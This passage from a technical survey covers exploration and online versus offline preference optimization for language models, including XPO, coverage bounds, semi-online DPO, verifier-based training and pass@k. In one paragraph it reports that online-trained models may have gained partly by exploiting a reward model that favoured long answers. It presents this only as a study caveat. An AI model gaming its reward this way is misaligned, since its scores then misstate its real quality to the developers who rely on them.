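labels, where C is now the largest density ratio between the optimal policy and the starting model, and R_max is the largest possible reward. In the example, C is about a million. The exponential term is a ceiling, because reweighting by reward cannot make any response more likely by a larger factor.

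Other theoretical results seem to favour passive exploration. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study a learner that acts on its current estimates with no bonus for uncertainty. They prove that its total loss over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T, the same rate as for learners that explore actively. But the bound also contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is 485 million at β = 0.05. Their simulations used six possible actions and β = 1, where the factor is only 2.7, and the simple learner did slightly worse than the exploring ones. The simulations did not cover small values of β.

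Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, sets a weaker requirement than Kim and colleagues do. The learned reward only has to rank the best response first, and the model need not match the whole target distribution. If the best response beats every alternative by a fixed margin under every reward function the learner considers, even offline training needs only on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons for an expected loss of ε. This helps explain why simple methods often work well. The coverage problem remains, however, because the proof shows that the error shrinks exponentially but does not give the rate. Only pairs that contain response B can distinguish two reward functions that disagree only about B, and the starting model produces about two such pairs per million. Kang also compares only responses that the starting model can produce.

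### Adding a bonus for unfamiliar responses

Xie and colleagues' remedy, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), adds one term to the loss of online DPO:

α · Σ log π(ỹ_i),

where the ỹ_i are responses drawn from the starting model and α sets the strength of the term. Training minimizes the loss, so the term pushes down the probability of responses that the starting model often gives. That probability has to go somewhere else.

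In the two-response example, the first pair is almost certainly A and A, which provides no DPO gradient. The extra term then moves probability from A to B. In the next round the model produces B, and an annotator compares it with A. If B is better, the DPO loss keeps it likely, and if B is worse, further comparisons lower its probability again. This takes only a few labels instead of half a million pairs.

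In the earlier three-response example, the DPO loss did not determine how much probability went to the response nobody had judged. XPO makes use of this freedom, which harms offline DPO, by adding a bonus that favours giving that response more probability. This would be reckless with a fixed dataset, but it is useful when an annotator will judge the next response.

The bonus is a form of optimism, the rule of acting as though uncertain options are good. The formula behind DPO can be rearranged as

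V = r(y) − β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)),

where V = β · log Z is the best value that the KL-penalized objective can reach. For a response whose reward the comparisons have settled, a lower probability implies a higher V. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the bonus therefore selects one that implies something better exists elsewhere. Either it does, or the next labels correct the mistake.

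XPO's guarantee replaces coverage by the starting model with coverability, which measures coverage by the best possible data source. In the two-response example, an even mixture of A and B covers every policy with a density ratio of at most 2, so coverability is at most 2 even though C is about a million. After T rounds, XPO's shortfall is at most on the order of

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2·R_max) · √(C_cov · log|Π| / T),

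up to logarithmic factors. C_cov is coverability, |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, and V_max bounds their implicit rewards. The factor e^(2·R_max) comes from the Bradley–Terry model, as in the guarantee for χPO. For softmax policies with d features, Foster and colleagues restate the result as about d²/ε² labels, regardless of what the starting model covers.

Coverability is small only if the policies have something in common. If the correct response is a random 12-character password and every password needs its own policy, coverability is about 3 × 10^21, so no data source covers all the policies well. Active exploration can't help there, because a failed guess gives no information about which of the remaining passwords is correct.

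XPO draws one response from the current model and the other from the starting model. Xie and colleagues also found that the algorithm could fail to explore if both came from the current model. In the two-response example, a model that had moved most of its probability to B would mostly compare B with itself.

They tested XPO by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. A separate project had trained the same model on pairs made from the best and worst of eight responses, a simple way to widen the search that used four times as many responses:

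| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, two responses per prompt | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, two responses per prompt | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Iterative DPO, best and worst of eight | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO did better than iterative DPO with the same amount of data. But Xie and colleagues report that win rates on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, can differ by three or four points between random seeds, more than XPO's advantage on either. These benchmarks also measure general helpfulness, so they do not show whether the model found responses it would otherwise never have sampled.

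Some other exploration bonuses do not encourage exploration. Li and colleagues analyse bonuses that favour reward functions under which the KL-penalized objective can reach a high value, and prove that, with the usual KL penalty, these bonuses leave the resulting policies unchanged. Intuitively, raising every reward by the same constant increases the bonus but changes neither the comparisons nor the policy. Li and colleagues propose that a bonus should push hardest towards responses that earlier policies seldom gave. XPO's term meets this criterion, because its downward push on a response is proportional to the starting model's probability of giving it. Li and colleagues' own method adjusts the reward according to the starting model's probabilities, and generally did better than passive exploration in their experiments.

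### Exploration saves labels, but coverage still costs samples

The XPO example had only two responses, so any probability that left A had to go to B. A real prompt has an astronomical number of possible responses, and an algorithm must find the right one before anyone can judge it. Foster and colleagues therefore count the responses that receive a label separately from the responses the algorithm draws from a model. Active exploration can make the number of labeled responses independent of coverage, but they prove that it cannot do the same for the number of responses drawn.

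Their framework uses softmax policies with d features and lets the algorithm sample from any policy of that form. The algorithm learns a response's features only after drawing it. In the hardest problems, one hidden response has a high reward and the starting model rarely gives it. An algorithm can try to guess the parameters that would make this response likely, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d. Otherwise, it has to draw about C responses from the starting model until the hidden one appears. With rewards scaled so that R_max = 1 and d at least 1/β³, any algorithm must draw at least on the order of

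min{C, e^(1/(2β))}

responses, unless it asks for labels on a number of responses comparable to the total number possible. If C is a million, this is about 22,000 draws at β = 0.05 and a million at β = 0.03. A cleverer exploration bonus would not change this.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and a number of draws that grows only polynomially with C. In its first phase, it draws many pairs of responses from the starting model and computes the difference between the features of the two responses in each pair. If the pairs it has already kept cover the direction of that difference well, it discards the new pair. Otherwise, it obtains reward labels for both responses and keeps them. The number of labels therefore depends on the number of features, not on the number of draws.

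In the second phase, the algorithm fits a reward to its labelled data and then uses rejection sampling, drawing responses from the starting model and accepting each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. If a response's features are still too uncertain, the algorithm treats the response as no better than the one it is compared with, whatever its estimated reward. This keeps errors in the estimate from steering the algorithm toward responses that the starting model almost never gives, and it limits sampling to about C draws per accepted response. The algorithm then uses new labels to improve the reward estimate.

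The resulting policy also needs about C draws to produce each response, so using it takes a lot of computation. The computation for training is polynomial but can still be enormous. With ten features, R_max = 1, β = ε = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the bounds are about 10,000 labels and 10^13 draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result shows how these requirements grow, but it is far from a practical method.

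Foster and colleagues also prove that modifying the training loss is not enough to achieve this. Online DPO and XPO explore only by sampling from ordinary softmax policies. Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, no algorithm that explores this way can always keep both its number of labels and its running time low, even if the running time is allowed to grow exponentially with 1/β. XPO's guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum of its loss, and the exploration term makes that minimum hard to find. The result does not apply to SpannerSampling because it uses extra computation to filter samples.

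Kim and colleagues describe a variant of online DPO that needs only two rounds and whose data requirement does not depend on coverage, which appears to contradict the lower bound. The variant takes half its data from the current model and half from a fixed mixture of prompts and responses whose features vary in every direction. But to compute this mixture, a developer must already know the features of every possible response. This is feasible for a short list of options, but not for a language model, because nobody can list all the responses it could write.

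The practical savings from deliberate exploration depend on whether generating or labeling responses takes more time or money. If people label the responses, or a proof checker takes hours, avoiding a million labels saves a lot even if the model still has to generate a million responses. If a verifier can check an answer in a fraction of a second, generation takes more resources than labeling, so a method that reduces only the number of labels saves little.

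### Exploring one step at a time

An algorithm can need far fewer draws if it explores parts of a response instead of whole responses. In the earlier example of a target that doubles every token's probability, the density ratio passes a million after 20 tokens, but the ratio for any one token is 2. An algorithm that samples whole responses has to get all 20 tokens right at once, while one that can return to a promising beginning and try different continuations doesn't have to start over each time.

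Foster and colleagues prove that this can replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens. Their algorithm first learns to choose the last token, then uses what it has learned to choose earlier ones. A step can also be longer than one token, such as a lemma in a proof. The number of labels remains polynomial, and the number of draws grows polynomially with the largest ratio for a single step.

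This requires the stronger assumption that the optimal policy has the softmax form at every step, meaning that simple features of an unfinished response predict how well it can turn out. A reward that is linear in the features of the finished response does not guarantee this. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept, because its dependence on the other quantities is much worse than SpannerSampling's. The result also doesn't help if one necessary step is very rare. If the starting model gives a key lemma once in a million attempts, the ratio for that step is still about a million.

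### When reweighting alone is enough

Methods such as GRPO reweight sampled responses by their rewards without tracking uncertainty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, ask when such a rule can succeed. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms, each with an unknown chance of success. Their learner picks arms at random but favours those with higher observed success rates, and it gradually strengthens that preference.

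This rule can fail badly when there are few arms. If the better of two arms fails on its first trial, the learner may settle on the worse one and lose the difference between their success rates in every later round. Overman and Bayati prove that the rule works when there are many arms and enough of them are nearly optimal. They assume that the share of arms with a success rate above 1 − ε is roughly proportional to ε. With m arms and T rounds, the total expected loss is then on the order of m + T/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 200 lost successes, or 2% of the rounds.

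This is because mistakes do less harm. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten of the 100 arms succeed more than 90% of the time. An unlucky early result may lead the learner to abandon one of these, but others remain. When the learner tries an arm other than the one that currently looks best, that arm is usually good too. With only two arms, there is a 19% chance that at least one is this good.

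Overman and Bayati compare this to a language model with a reasonable chance of solving a problem, which may have many routes to a correct answer, so reweighting needs to find only some of them. They present the comparison as an analogy, not a theorem about GRPO. However, their learner begins by trying every arm once, which takes about m rounds, and a language model cannot try every response. The analysis therefore explains why plain reweighting can work once good responses appear in the samples, but not how a model would find them if they were very rare.

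### Starting from offline preferences

Online labels are expensive and developers often already have preference data, so it makes sense to explore only where those data lack coverage. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines a fixed dataset with XPO. In each round, the algorithm collects a label for one new pair of responses and adds a random batch of recorded comparisons. It then minimizes the DPO loss on the old and new pairs together, with XPO's exploration term. The similarly named HyPO, described earlier, also samples from the current model but does not collect labels for those samples.

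If the recorded comparisons already determine how 14 of 16 features affect the reward, the online rounds need to learn the effects of only the other two. Purely online training would have to learn all 16, and purely offline training would have to guess the missing two. Bose and colleagues prove that combining offline data with online rounds can need fewer samples than either approach alone. For problems with linear structure, they show that the combination can beat the lower bounds for purely offline and purely online methods.

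Earlier hybrid theories, including the one by Xiong and colleagues, assumed that the data or the starting model already covered the optimal policy. Bose and colleagues don't assume this. Their algorithm can benefit from a dataset so incomplete that every offline method might learn a bad policy from it, because the online rounds can correct the dataset's errors. But the algorithm minimizes the same kind of loss as XPO, so it has the same difficult optimization problem.

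A fixed dataset can also reduce the number of samples needed if it contains responses that the starting model would almost never give, as in distillation. Foster and colleagues' lower bound does not apply then, because it assumes that the algorithm can get responses only by sampling from its own policies.

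## Measured gaps between offline and online training

Generating responses during training takes extra computation, so a developer with a fixed dataset needs to know how much online training would improve the model. Worst-case theorems don't give that amount for a particular language model, but researchers can measure it by comparing online and offline training with the same loss, starting model and source of labels. Several groups have run such comparisons since 2024, and some also tried to find out what causes the difference.

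### A controlled comparison from 2024

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used four preference datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena, a site where people judge chatbots. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to measure the quality of any response, treated its judgements as the truth, and used it to relabel all the comparisons.

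The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabelled comparisons with the IPO loss. The online method first fitted a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, to the same comparisons. It then drew pairs of responses from the current policy, used the smaller preference model to pick the winner of each pair, and applied the same loss. The online method therefore received no extra information from the golden model during training. After training, the golden model compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline.

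Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence from the starting model, which shows how much quality each method gets for a given amount of movement away from that model. With both methods, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, a pattern called over-optimization. At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. Tuning probably favoured offline training, because its results pooled runs with several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online method used one fixed setting.

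One possible cause of the gap is that an online run sees more varied responses, since the policy keeps changing. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run (32 pairs per step for 4,000 steps). Training a fresh copy of the starting model on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the copy makes the same updates in the same sequence. They shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline. The responses and labels were the same, but the results were little better than with the original offline data. The exception was Chat Arena, where training on the shuffled pairs came close to the online result, although the gap there had been fairly small to begin with.

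The gap may also arise because the original responses were too poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs of responses from the policy at the end of the online run, which had a high win rate, and labeled them with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly, and its win rate stayed far below that of the policy that generated them.

This result conflicts with the usual theory, in which the ideal offline policy improves on whatever policy generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data source gives every response some probability. A related explanation may be that IPO compares two responses, so when both are excellent, the model learns which is slightly better but not how to write either. An imitation term would teach it that, but these runs did not include one.

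### Better classifiers that write worse responses

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also classify preferences. Given two responses, it favours the one whose probability has risen more relative to the starting model. Researchers could therefore check whether offline policies write worse responses because they have learned the preferences less accurately.

The smaller preference models classified 70% to 90% of their training comparisons correctly, and the offline policies classified about 60% to 70% correctly. The online policies stayed just below 50%, no better than guessing, yet they produced the best responses. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Tang and colleagues conclude that making an offline policy a better classifier is unlikely to improve its responses much.

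They attribute this to the way the training pairs change during online training. As soon as the policy learns to separate the current pairs, it begins to produce different ones, so it never becomes good at ranking any fixed set, even though it keeps moving probability towards better responses. A policy's ranking of two responses that it would almost never write also has little effect on what users see. A policy can therefore rank such pairs accurately and still write poor responses, much as Curci and colleagues found for models trained on a single pair of generators.

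The preference model that guides online training grew less accurate on the online policy's responses as they became less like the comparisons it had learned from. This may partly explain why online training also over-optimized.

Tang and colleagues found that the online advantage persisted with larger policies and with a loss that does not contrast pairs. However, they used models that are small by current standards, and they used another model in place of human judgement. The experiment is good evidence about the causes of the gap in that setting, but not about the size of the gap in current systems.

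### How this fits with the coverage theorems

According to the separation theorems, DPO-style losses need data covering every policy, whereas RLHF can manage with less. If the online run's data have better coverage, they should have helped more than they did in the shuffling test, so the result might seem to refute the idea that coverage matters.

The saved data certainly cover the policy at the end of the run. Write π_t for the policy at step t and T for the number of steps. The pooled source is

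μ = (π₁ + π₂ + … + π_T)/T,

so μ(y) is at least π_T(y)/T for every response, and the density ratio π_T(y)/μ(y) is at most T. With 4,000 steps, the ratio can't exceed 4,000. If the policy barely changed over the last tenth of the run, the ratio is at most about 10. A pessimistic learner could use such data well, according to the single-policy guarantees described earlier.

IPO isn't such a learner. The data cover only the path that one run took, while the theorem for DPO-style losses requires coverage of every policy that training might reach. Once the pairs are shuffled, the new run takes a different path and makes different mistakes. If it starts to favour a bad response that the original run never tried, the shuffled dataset contains no comparison that would correct this. An online learner would soon generate that response, see it lose a comparison and make it less likely. Fujimoto and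 colleagues' second robot agent had the same problem when it trained on data that another agent had collected.

The order of the training pairs also matters. At the start of shuffled training, most pairs may come from later policies, whose responses the model would rarely write. Near the end, many come from early policies that the model no longer resembles. If a tenth of the online run produced responses resembling the model's current output, only about a tenth of each shuffled batch is directly informative about that output, compared with nearly the whole batch in the online run.

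The test is therefore evidence against the claim that online training performs better because its data are more diverse overall. A model may still need data near its current behaviour at each step, which is also the kind of coverage that improves during training in Kim and colleagues' theory. Two other results support this explanation. Shuffling the data slightly did no harm, but shuffling it more thoroughly lowered performance. And of the changes Tang and colleagues made to the offline dataset, only generating responses close to those of the starting policy helped.

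Two other comparisons from 2024 also favoured online training. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues found that PPO did better than offline DPO, including on code contests. That comparison can't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because the two methods differ in their loss as well as their data. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues argued that online methods do better when the learned reward is highest for responses outside the preference data.

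### How often the responses need refreshing

If the data only have to stay near the current model, a developer might not need new responses at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this by varying how often they copied the current model into the response generator. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a verifier. The offline pairs came from the starting model itself, and the same verifier labelled the responses in every run:

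| Training | Steps between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on MATH-500 and a little under half on NuminaMath. Refreshing the generator every 100 steps was enough to recover the rest. The methods in the last four rows differ too little to rank, especially on AMC23, where the standard errors are around five points.

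In this experiment, the freshness of the responses mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO and GRPO reached similar scores even though their losses are very different, whereas the scores of offline and online DPO were not similar despite their shared loss.

For open-ended instructions, a fixed reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The test scores come from two language-model judges, GPT-4o and an older version of GPT-4:

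| Training | Steps between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, older GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.0 | 27.8 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 39.4 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 59.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 58.5 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 55.0 |

Offline DPO captured only about a quarter of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval. Semi-online training again came close to fully online training, except on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where the model refreshed every 10 steps scored about seven points below the fully online one. Under the older judge, the two scored almost the same. Refreshing the model only every 100 steps made training unstable here. The dataset had only 1,000 prompts, and 32 steps made a full pass.

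Part of the large online gain may come from exploiting the reward model, which favoured long answers. Responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. To account for this, Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints with a length-adjusted reward and used benchmarks that control for length, but they acknowledge that some reward hacking is possible.

The gains also depended on the training task. Online DPO on instructions alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on instructions and mathematics together instead raised it to 57.3%, nearly as high as training on mathematics alone.

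Training on fresh responses does not guarantee continued exploration. In the mathematics runs with refreshed responses, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell substantially, so the model's samples became less varied. Lanchantin and colleagues added a reward for entropy but found it hard to keep entropy stable.

Semi-online training lets many machines generate responses in parallel between refreshes, without waiting for the latest update. However, the experiments used only one starting model, so the best refresh interval could be quite different for another model or task.

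### Whether checking is easier than writing

It is puzzling that fresh responses help when a frozen reward model scores them, because they add no human judgements to the comparisons that DPO could use directly. Swamy and colleagues make this point precise with the data-processing inequality from information theory, which implies that passing data through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot create any.

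One hypothesis is that online training helps on tasks where checking a response is easier than writing one. Online training first learns a fairly simple checker from the comparisons, then uses computation to find a policy that scores well under it. Offline training has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the same limited data.

A reward model can be easier to learn than a policy. In a maze, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A policy has to pick the right direction in every cell, and a few example routes don't provide enough information for that. Language models face a similar difficulty because they generate one token at a time. Choosing each token well requires accounting for how every possible continuation might turn out, whereas a reward model scores the finished response. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over token probabilities,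 so learning it is as hard as learning the policy.

Swamy and colleagues tested this on the TL;DR summarization task with Pythia models. They used the DPO loss throughout and trained the reward model from the same starting model and comparisons as the offline policy. For what they call online DPO, they sampled 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o compared the final summaries with ones that people had written:

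| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the starting model took the same number of training steps as one pass of offline DPO, so extra training doesn't explain its advantage. But all the responses in each online run were sampled before its updates began, so by this report's definitions each run trained offline on newly generated pairs. Only the second round sampled from an improved model. Pairing the best and worst of 25 responses may also have helped, because it gives a wider contrast than an ordinary pair.

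Several other explanations did poorly in their tests. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%, although more fresh samples should have helped further if they worked mainly by making optimization easier. Weak regularization in offline training can't be the whole cause, because all the runs used the same regularization. HyPO, which Song and colleagues designed to fix that weakness, also falls short of online methods.

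In another test, Swamy and colleagues examined whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. They replaced the human comparisons with pairs sampled only from the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then scored 56.8%, and online DPO from the starting model scored 58.8%. A further round of online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model, reached 65.2%. They emphasize the last score as evidence that a reward model trained on narrow data can still improve a policy. The scores also fit the explanation that online training helps by supplying data near the current model. Replacing offline data from the starting model with new samples from the same model made little difference, while sampling from the improved model helped much more.

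The reward models provide evidence that checking is simpler than generating. On held-out comparisons, the separate 1.4-billion-parameter reward model had an average likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues also used reward models to choose the best of up to 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one.

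Two further experiments used tasks on which the advantage of online training was expected to disappear. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, so writing a summary was hardly more complicated than checking one. Online DPO raised the offline model's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a hidden reference summary a response reproduces in order. Checking responses accurately would require knowledge of the reference summaries, and a model with that knowledge could write them out. Online DPO did not help, scoring 0.352 against 0.354 for offline DPO.

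Both results match the prediction, but other explanations predict them too. Two-word summaries are much easier to cover, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only 2.5 billion two-token strings and each density ratio is a product of just two factors. The coverage account therefore also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, no reward model could learn the hidden references for new prompts, so online training had an inaccurate reward. Any account in which online training relies on an accurate reward would predict no gain.

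The theoretical basis is also incomplete. The policy and the reward model used nearly the same network, so the number of functions each could represent doesn't explain why one would need less data than the other. Swamy and colleagues' explanation depends on neural networks needing fewer examples to learn simple functions. They cite several possible reasons for this but don't settle on one, and they present their hypothesis only as the one with the least evidence against it.

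Fresh samples could still help directly despite the data-processing inequality, which limits what an ideal learner could extract from the comparisons. DPO may extract much less. For a real learner, sampling reveals where the current policy disagrees with the reward model. Both this benefit and the simplicity of checking could matter, because finding these disagreements is useful only if the reward model judges them correctly.

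Under the hypothesis, the gap should also vanish with enough human comparisons, because they would eventually determine the policy completely. In the first version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues found that the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of data, although it is about six points in the later version's main comparison. They conclude that summarization would need many more comparisons than the dataset contains. A steady gap is therefore compatible with the hypothesis but gives it little support.

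When a program verifies the answers, the gap between online and offline training is less puzzling, because each check of a new answer adds information that no earlier dataset contained. Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics results can therefore be explained without assuming that the model learned a simple checker, since the developer already had one.

### How close offline training can come

A verifier also makes it easy to build a good offline dataset. Verma and Ravindran (2026), in *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, tested G2D, which uses a short online run to produce data for offline training. The starting model first trains with GRPO for a set number of steps. The partly trained model then answers each mathematics problem eight times, and a verifier marks the answers. For every problem with both correct and incorrect answers, the method keeps one of each as a pair. A fresh copy of the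 starting model then trains on these pairs with DPO, so any improvement must come through the data rather than from continuing the GRPO run.

Verma and Ravindran trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. These are selected results on MATH-500:

| Training | Qwen score | Qwen GPU-hours | Llama score | Llama GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | – | 45.8% | – |
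| DPO on the starting model's answers | 56.2% | 2.2 | 47.1% | 2.6 |
| 150 GRPO steps for data, then DPO | 62.4% | 3.8 | 46.4% | 4.5 |
| 500 GRPO steps for data, then DPO | 58.5% | 10.4 | 49.4% | 11.4 |
| 1,000 GRPO steps for data, then DPO | 57.6% | 20.8 | 47.9% | 21.8 |
| GRPO for 1,000 steps, groups of 2 | 51.6% | 26.6 | 46.1% | 27.2 |
| GRPO for 1,000 steps, groups of 4 | 53.2% | 52.2 | 47.5% | 54.2 |

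The best Qwen run beat both GRPO runs and used about a seventh as much computation as the less compute-intensive of the two. For Llama, the best result needed a longer online run and the advantage was smaller. Verma and Ravindran attribute the difference to formatting. The verifier could not parse about 30% of Llama's initial answers, so some correct solutions went into the dataset as rejected ones until online training improved the format.

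GRPO was unusually weak in this experiment. It used groups of two answers, which give no gradient when both are right or both are wrong. That happens on 52% of attempts even for a problem that the model solves 40% of the time. The GRPO runs also cut answers off at 384 tokens, before many of Llama's solutions reached a final answer. The limits for the answers collected for DPO were higher, at 512 tokens for Qwen and 896 for Llama. Verma and Ravindran say that better GRPO settings might narrow the gap and that their comparison applies only to limited computing budgets. The improvement from DPO's 56.2% to 62.4% is better evidence for the method, because those two runs differ mainly in which model wrote the pairs.

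Their explanation for that improvement is less well supported. The number of pairs hardly changed, falling from 708 without online training to 691 after 150 steps. They argue that the pairs became more informative because more of them came from problems the model got right about half the time. But across the six lengths of online training, this measure's correlation with the final score was only 0.37, and with six points it would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

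The choice of problems also made exploration less necessary. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, all eight of the Qwen model's answers were wrong for 66% of problems, so those problems could not yield pairs. Verma and Ravindran replaced that level with an easier one, which raised the share of problems yielding a pair from 26% to 47%. This was sensible on a small budget, but it left out many of the problems where searching for new solutions would matter most.

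A better offline loss may also help. In mathematics, right and wrong solutions often share most of their steps, so pushing down a wrong solution can also push down steps that a right one needs. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, reduce this effect by weighting each update according to where training seems to be heading. They estimate the future probability of a token as proportional to

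π(y)^(1+λ) / π_ref(y)^λ.

Suppose training has lowered the probability of a token in a wrong solution from 0.6 to 0.5. With λ = 2, the estimate is 0.5³/0.6² ≈ 0.35, before normalization. An update for a wrong solution whose tokens all changed this way would get a weight of about 0.35 instead of 0.5, so the updates shrink earlier in training.

Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on eight of its own answers per problem. Its average score over seven sets of mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.8% to 51.8%, compared with 47.9% for DPO. The method was about as accurate as GRPO and DAPO but used far fewer GPU-hours. The gain was much smaller with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose average rose from 29.6% to 30.9%, while DPO left it almost unchanged at 29.7%. At least for the Qwen model, some of the gap between standard DPO and online training is therefore due to the loss function.

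Savings of this kind matter more for agents that search the web and write research reports, since each attempt can take many steps. Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis predicts a larger online advantage on such tasks because they require longer planning. *OffSeeker* (2026) nevertheless trains a research agent without online reinforcement learning. A model trained by imitation makes several attempts at each task, and a strong language model scores them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The developers pair each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gives up to four pairs per task. After they dropped pairs with tied scores, about 21,000 remained for DPO.

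The pairs in *OffSeeker* and in Oh and colleagues' experiments came from the model about to be trained, and in G2D they came from a recently improved version of it. Although training was offline, the data began close to the model's own behaviour, so developers who reuse a public dataset from other models can't assume the same results. Even a model's own samples may not be enough, since Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO used them and still scored five points lower than online DPO on MATH-500.

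## Whether training with verifiers goes beyond the starting model

Online training can raise a model's average score by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally or by enabling it to solve problems it never solved before, so the average alone cannot show whether training extends what the model can do. To separate these effects, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and count the problems it solves at least once.

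### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem with p = 0.01 has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@128 of 72%.

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers draw n responses, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

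where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain no correct one. With 10 responses, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, it is 56/120, so the estimate is 53%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula would give 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average. The pass@k of a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

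Pass@k at a large k is a practical test of coverage, because a model will usually solve a problem within k attempts if its correct responses have a combined probability well above 1/k. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has an 88% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Success can also come from lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. A program is much less likely to pass a set of tests by luck. Pass@k also varies with the prompt, the sampling temperature and the limit on response length, so a low value may reflect the test conditions more than the model.

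### Ahead on one attempt, behind on many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Another group had trained these with GRPO straight after pretraining, rewarding only correctness. Yue and colleagues gave the original and trained versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 responses per problem.

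The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other 7.

The pass@k curves of the starting and trained models can cross. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one success rate to 100% and lowers the other to 0%. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, while pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%. The exact solution to the RLVR objective would never lower pass@k, because it makes every correct response to a prompt more likely. But in a real network, updates from other problems can make rare correct answers less likely on a problem for which every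 sampled group contains only wrong answers.

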